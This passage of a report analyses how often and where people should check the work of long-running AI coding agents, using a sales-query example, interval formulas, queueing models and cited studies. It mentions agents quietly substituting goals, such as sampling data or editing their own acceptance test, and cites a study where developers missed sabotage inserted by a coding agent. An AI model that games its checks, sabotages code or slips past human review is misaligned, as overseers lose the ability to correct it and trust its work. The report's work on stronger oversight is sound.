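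If errors do cluster, the engineer should check again soon after finding one. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a trial-and-error method for computers with an unknown failure rate, which starts with a guess and can halve or double it depending on whether failures occur. The engineer could adjust the interval between checks the same way.

**A check only finds past errors, but an early conversation with the engineer may also improve later work.** *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) includes this effect in a model where a person can review only some stages of a task and feedback at one stage guides the agent in later ones. The model balances the cost of the reviews against the mismatch between the finished work and what the person wanted. If the engineer explains after 30 minutes why small shops matter, the agent can use that for the next three and a half hours. This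 is a reason to schedule the first check-in earlier than the interval formula suggests.

Both the formulas and the recursion assume that errors only waste time, so they don't account for irreversible harm. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, which is the purpose of an approval gate.

### How much work to put in one review

A review can cover a single tool call, a milestone or the whole task. A single tool call is the easiest to read but seldom shows the agent's goal. For example, a request to edit the shop query looks much the same whether the agent is combining queries or sampling transactions. The whole task contains evidence of that goal, but the engineer has to find it among four hours of changes.

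The interval formula helps to explain why reviews shouldn't be too small. Each check takes a fixed amount of time for tasks such as stopping other work and rereading the request, plus reading time that grows with the amount of work the agent has done. If reading time grows in proportion to the work, total reading time is the same whatever the interval, so only the fixed time should go into the formula. With 2 minutes of fixed time, the best interval is 49 minutes. If each change gets harder to understand as later changes build on it, the engineer should review less than 49 minutes of work at once.

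A milestone is usually the best unit of work to review. Peng and colleagues recommend defining each stage of a task by an acceptance condition, a test that decides whether the stage is complete, rather than by a number of turns or tool calls. Those counts are a poor measure of progress, because one command can change hundreds of files and an agent may need dozens of turns to find a single bug. On the sales job, a stop after 20 tool calls might come in the middle of an edit, when the new query doesn't run yet. If the agent stops when the query's results match last Tuesday's totals, the engineer has something to judge.

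Short fixed limits nevertheless seem common. A survey of 86 deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Such a limit keeps each review small, but reviewing ten steps of reading files and ten steps of rewriting queries takes very different amounts of attention.

Acceptance conditions also have weaknesses. A task can be divided in many ways, so someone who knows the work should choose the stages. The test must also measure the right thing. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a reviewing agent disagreed with 1.4% of the results from tests written by hand to check the software's behavior, and with 32.4% of those from tests inherited from earlier code changes. An engineer who reuses an old test as an acceptance condition should first check that it covers what was requested.

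Stages also vary in length, so they won't end exactly at the intervals the formula gives, but this matters little. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe a simple rule for programs that can save their work only between tasks. Once the best interval has passed, the program saves at the end of the current task. In one of their examples, a program that could save only every 20 minutes still achieved about 99% of the best possible efficiency.

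Grouping steps into stages can also speed up diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues point out that a user could check the larger groups first and then look only inside the one that went wrong. With 16 steps, the user could check the state halfway through, then halfway through the faulty half, and so on, finding the first error in four looks instead of up to 16. This works only if the user can recognise a wrong state and the error is still visible in later states.

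### Where to stop on the sales job

In this example, as before, a check-in takes 3 minutes and the agent makes one serious error in 600 minutes. If the harness attaches a fresh comparison of old and new totals, the engineer might catch 80% of errors, which gives an interval of about 50 minutes between check-ins. The agent finishes its plan after 20 minutes and is ready to deploy after four hours.

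| Checkpoint | When it happens | What the engineer reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | At about 20 minutes | Which figures must match, the tolerance, and what to do if an exact rewrite is too slow |
| First check-in | When the first rewritten query is ready, or at 70 minutes at the latest | The new query and the totals for several small shops |
| Second and third check-ins | At the end of a stage, at about 120 and 170 minutes | Changes since the last review, a new comparison and the agent's own decisions |
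| Triggered check-in | When running time drops sharply | The change responsible and its effect on the totals |
| Gate on the comparison test | Before any edit to the test | The exact edit, beside the original request |
| Gate on deployment | At about 240 minutes | A full comparison on data the agent hasn't seen, with every region and shop listed |

The plan gets a careful review because changes are easiest to make at that stage. The first check-in could reasonably come before 70 minutes, since early errors did the most harm in the experiment and whatever the engineer explains then can improve the rest of the run.

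There is no check-in at 220 minutes, although one would be due under the 50-minute interval. Between 170 and 220 minutes, the agent has about an 8% chance of making a serious error. Finding it at 220 instead of at the deployment gate would save 20 minutes of work, so the check-in would save less than 2 minutes on average and take 3. The same calculation supports the check-in at 120 minutes. It also covers 50 minutes of work, but finding an error then instead of at 170 saves 50 minutes, or about 4 on average. Even if the engineer catches only 80% of errors, the average saving is slightly more than the 3 minutes the check-in takes.

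The triggered check-in and the two gates happen at particular events, regardless of the interval. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating attention before changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who assigned the task. Deployment is hard to reverse and affects other people, so it should get the most thorough review of the run even if every earlier check-in went well.

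Between check-ins, the harness can compare totals for a few randomly chosen shops after every change and alert the engineer only if one changes, so the checks otherwise take none of the engineer's time. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues show that, in computing, adding quick checks between full ones can be worthwhile even if the quick checks miss some errors.

If plan approval takes 5 minutes and the deployment review takes 6, the scheduled checkpoints together take 20 minutes of the engineer's time. After a few similar jobs, the engineer can replace the invented numbers with real ones by recording how long each check took and how much work the agent had to redo. At the best interval, the total time spent checking should roughly equal the total time spent redoing work. If checking takes much longer, the engineer can space the check-ins further apart, but only after planting a known error or two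 to make sure the reviews catch such errors.

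## What checkpoints cost in time, throughput and autonomy

The engineer spends about 20 minutes reading and deciding at the checkpoints on the sales job. The agent may also sit idle until the engineer gets to its request, and the request interrupts whatever else the engineer was doing. If a task needs enough supervision, the engineer may as well do it by hand.

### The agent's idle time

Suppose an agent stops four times during 240 minutes of work. Each time, it waits 25 minutes for the engineer to respond and another 3 while the engineer reviews. The run takes

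> 240 + 4 × (25 + 3) = 352 minutes

That is 47% longer, although the engineer spends only 12 minutes reviewing. Reviewing twice as fast would save 6 minutes in total, while responding after 5 minutes instead of 25 would save 80 minutes.

Idle time also affects how often the agent should stop. With a 3-minute check and one serious error in 600 minutes of work, the best interval between checks was 60 minutes. If each check holds up the agent for 28 minutes and somebody is waiting for the report, the formula should use 28 minutes instead of 3, and the best interval rises to √(2 × 28 × 600), or about 183 minutes. An engineer who answers quickly shortens that interval. If nobody needs the report until next week, the agent's idle time hardly matters and the best interval is still 60 minutes.

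Much agent work can tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond, mostly because they did background work that people would have done more slowly.

When an agent handles a stream of short cases, the share that goes to a person matters most. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) sets out a simple model of this, without measurements:

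> average time per case = agent's time + share of cases sent to a person × time until the person decides

If the agent takes 10 minutes per case, a human decision takes four hours and 30% of cases need one, the average case takes 82 minutes. Making the agent twice as fast would save 5 minutes per case on average, while sending half as many cases to a person would save 36.

Real waits vary widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers. The median wait for the user was 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes, and a few very long ones raised the mean to 46.7 minutes. Waiting for the user took up 92.3% of session time, or 64.3% with the human time capped at an hour. These waits are gaps between requests, so they include time spent reading results and deciding what to ask next. They only roughly indicate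 how long an approval takes, but they suggest that 25 minutes is long for someone at their desk.

A paused agent can also use up computing capacity, because the server has to keep the processed conversation in memory to resume quickly. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (Choi and Joshi, 2026) found that holding 72 paused conversations in the processors' memory cut the rate at which the server completed other requests by 41%. When the conversations were discarded instead, a resumed agent took about 0.7 seconds to start responding rather than 0.07, a difference nobody would notice after a half-hour wait. The provider bears most of the expense, but some of it can reach the customer. Zhu and colleagues found that reading saved context costs roughly a tenth as much as processing it again, and that users' pauses often outlast the saved copy.

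### The reviewer's attention

If the engineer needs another 10 minutes to get back into other work after each interruption (an invented figure), the four stops take up 52 minutes of the engineer's time instead of 12.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 people at a large technology company who used agents every day and whose waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Some came back later than they had intended. Ten often watched the agent. One of them stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder, but watching mostly felt like wasted time. The waits were also hard to plan around. One person said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

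Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's that lists the decisions the agent is making and answers questions about the run. In a test with 16 people, participants switched away less, felt less distracted and noticed requirements they had left out of their requests. But their mental workload rose, as it did for people who edited plans in the experiment on flawed plans.

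### Tasks no longer worth delegating

Suppose a small fix would take the engineer 15 minutes by hand. If writing the request takes 5 minutes and four reviews take 3 minutes each, delegating the fix loses 2 minutes even if the agent makes no mistakes. With one review, delegating saves 7 minutes. So a team that requires the same number of checkpoints for every task will stop giving agents small jobs, even though mistakes in many of those jobs would be easy to fix.

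Short interventions don't guarantee that an agent saves time either. In tests of web-browsing agents, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measured human intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds. On average, participants were neutral about whether they had finished sooner than they would have alone, because the agent's steps were slow.

### Several agents and one reviewer

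If each agent needs one 3-minute review per hour of work, a reviewer who does nothing else can supervise at most 20 agents. The schedule for the sales job takes 20 minutes of review over four hours, or 5 minutes per hour, which lowers the limit to 12 agents.

Queues form well before the limit because several agents may need an answer at once. If requests arrive at random and every review takes exactly 3 minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts as

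> wait = 3u / (2 × (1 − u)) minutes

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up.

| Agent-hours of work per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |

Going from 18 agent-hours to 19 adds about 6% to the work but more than doubles the wait. Real reviews vary in length, which makes queues even longer.

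Developers work with far fewer agents than this. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who had run several coding agents at once, eight of whom typically ran three. The developers forgot what they had asked each agent to do, and sometimes found that one had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. In a survey of 16 other developers, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing. Attention and memory probably limit how many agents a reviewer can supervise long before time does.

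Those 16 developers then tried ParallelPilot, which plans the work so that agents don't edit the same files, keeps a record of each session and flags agents that need attention. They completed 63% more tickets (small coding tasks) per minute with it than without it, and the average peak number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. Each test lasted only 20 minutes, and nobody had to review or merge code, so the study doesn't show that developers can check the work of more agents.

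### What pull requests show about throughput

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer, so the difference suggests that the prompts were slowing users down.

However, users or their companies chose auto mode, and those who chose it may already have been producing more. They may have had more experience with agents, newer projects or more routine work. Anthropic gives no method for the comparison and no figures from before the switch. A count of pull requests can't show whether the extra ones were useful. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the figure would measure the output lost to approving individual commands, which is very different from the output lost to three check-ins in a four-hour run.

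Comparing developers who use AI tools with those who don't can attribute to the tools a difference that existed before anyone used them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests with AI. Early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than their colleagues before they started using the tools.

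He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption. To account for company-wide trends, they also tracked developers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that output in April 2026 was 1.46 times the earlier level. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them.

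Human review did not keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company responded by relying more on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
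| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if people had a fixed amount of time for close reading, although a reviewer can also read code carefully and have nothing to add. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

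The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it provides little information about whether agents replaced the goals they were given, which can go unnoticed. The results also come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. They concern review of finished changes, so they can't show how the same reviewers would have done with checkpoints during the work.

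### Ways to reduce the delay

Most of the delay in the 352-minute run comes from the agent waiting while the engineer is busy. The simplest remedy is to let the agent work on other tasks until the engineer answers. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that does this by giving the agent a reference number for the pending call and having the harness notify it of the answer. The approval may be out of date by then, so *Faramesh* (2026) requires the harness to recheck an approved action against its policy and the current state before executing it.

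Answering later saves time only if the agent has useful work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, the agent could work on loading exchange rates while the engineer considers a change to the shop query. If it works for 15 minutes of each wait, the run takes 292 minutes instead of 352.

An agent that works on another task while it waits for approval can lose track of the first one. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents in sessions where they moved between unfinished tasks. Their completion rate on main tasks was 11.5 percentage points lower than in matched uninterrupted sessions, and every agent cost more to run. The benchmark doesn't test pauses for approval, but an agent that does other work during those pauses has to switch in much the same way. Giving the other work to a separate agent with its own session may avoid the problem, but it adds another agent to supervise.

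The agent can also continue the dependent work in a separate copy of the files, on the assumption that the engineer will approve. If the engineer says no, the harness discards the copy. With four stops and one rejection, the run takes 268 minutes plus the time to correct the rejected step. This works only while the effects stay inside the copy, so it can't cover a deployment or a payment. The engineer may also be reluctant to reject a change once the agent has built another half hour of work on it. Separate copies can be hard to combine, too. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had spent more time reconciling overlapping changes than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence.

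Batching puts several decisions into one stop. Two stops with 6-minute reviews would bring the run to 302 minutes and interrupt the engineer half as often. But the agent needs a way to keep working until the batch is ready, and an early wrong choice goes uncorrected for longer. Decisions that don't affect one another, such as the layout of a log file and the choice of test data, are good candidates for batching. A changed tolerance should go to the engineer immediately.

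Finally, the harness can apply a default if nobody answers in time. If two of the four questions are routine and the agent makes its own choice after 10 minutes, the run takes 316 minutes. But reviewers are most likely to miss the deadline when they are busy, so a permissive default removes oversight when it is already weakest. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, a 20-minute limit would have expired in about one in ten waits. Only choices that are easy to reverse and don't affect the goal should go ahead by default, and the next check-in should list them.

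| Method | Assumption | Length of run | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Four stops of 28 minutes | 352 minutes | Idle time |
| Independent work | The agent fills 15 minutes of each wait | 292 minutes | The agent loses track of the main task |
| Discardable copy | The engineer rejects one step in four | 268 minutes, plus the correction | Reluctance to discard work |
| Batching | Two stops with 6-minute reviews | 302 minutes | Errors survive longer |
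| Default after a timeout | Two routine questions expire after 10 minutes | 316 minutes | Decisions nobody made |

A team should measure how these methods affect its reviews as well as its running times, because if approvals become a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy allows. IMDA suggests tracking response times and rejection rates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends recording what an agent does during the delay when it hands over to a person.

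### How much autonomy to allow

The case for fewer stops is strongest when a run continues outside working hours. An agent that asks a question at 11 p.m. and gets an answer at 8 a.m. loses nine hours. According to Anthropic, the self-driving vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their pull requests ready for review by morning. *Agent-Native Applications* cites a 25-hour Codex run and Claude Code workflows that lasted several days. Experienced users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in a growing share of their sessions, which suggests that users find frequent stops excessive.

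These examples are successes that companies chose to publicise, so they show that long runs can work, but not how often they do. The runs also had other checks. The long Claude Code workflows, for instance, relied on automated tests to judge the results. An agent working without such tests has much less to catch its mistakes.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that fewer stops don't reduce the amount of checking the work needs. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but the checking moves elsewhere, often to a point when it is too late to intervene. Someone still has to set the agent's permissions beforehand and judge the result afterwards. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add that a long time horizon measured at a 50% success rate doesn't establish how long an agent can safely run unattended, partly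 because that rate is too low for many uses.

Checking at the end can become less thorough, as it did at the company in the pull-request study, where reviewers gave a written response to a smaller share of the work. Agents also write much faster than people read, with median output speeds of 34 to 47 tokens per second compared with about 5 for an adult reader, according to Long and colleagues. At that rate, reading even a careful selection of the output from a four-hour run can take a morning. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage inserted by a coding agent. By contrast, well-placed intermediate checks cut total completion time by about 14% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks took only a few minutes.

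The evidence against frequent stops mostly concerns permission prompts for routine commands. It is persuasive for those prompts but gives little reason to remove the few stops where a person can still correct the goal. Zhu and Cai suggest expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority is limited, failures will be detected and people can recover from them. Developers can use the same test to decide which stops to remove.

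If the engineer starts the sales job at 5 p.m., for example, the engineer should approve the agent's plan before leaving, and the agent should then work overnight on a copy of the data with no access to production. A check-in at 6:10 p.m. would leave the agent idle until morning, so the harness should instead compare the shop totals after every change, save each version, and stop the run if a total changes. If the agent tries sampling at 7 p.m., the harness stops the run within minutes. The job is unfinished at 9 a.m., but the engineer has lost no working time and can resume from the last version with correct figures.
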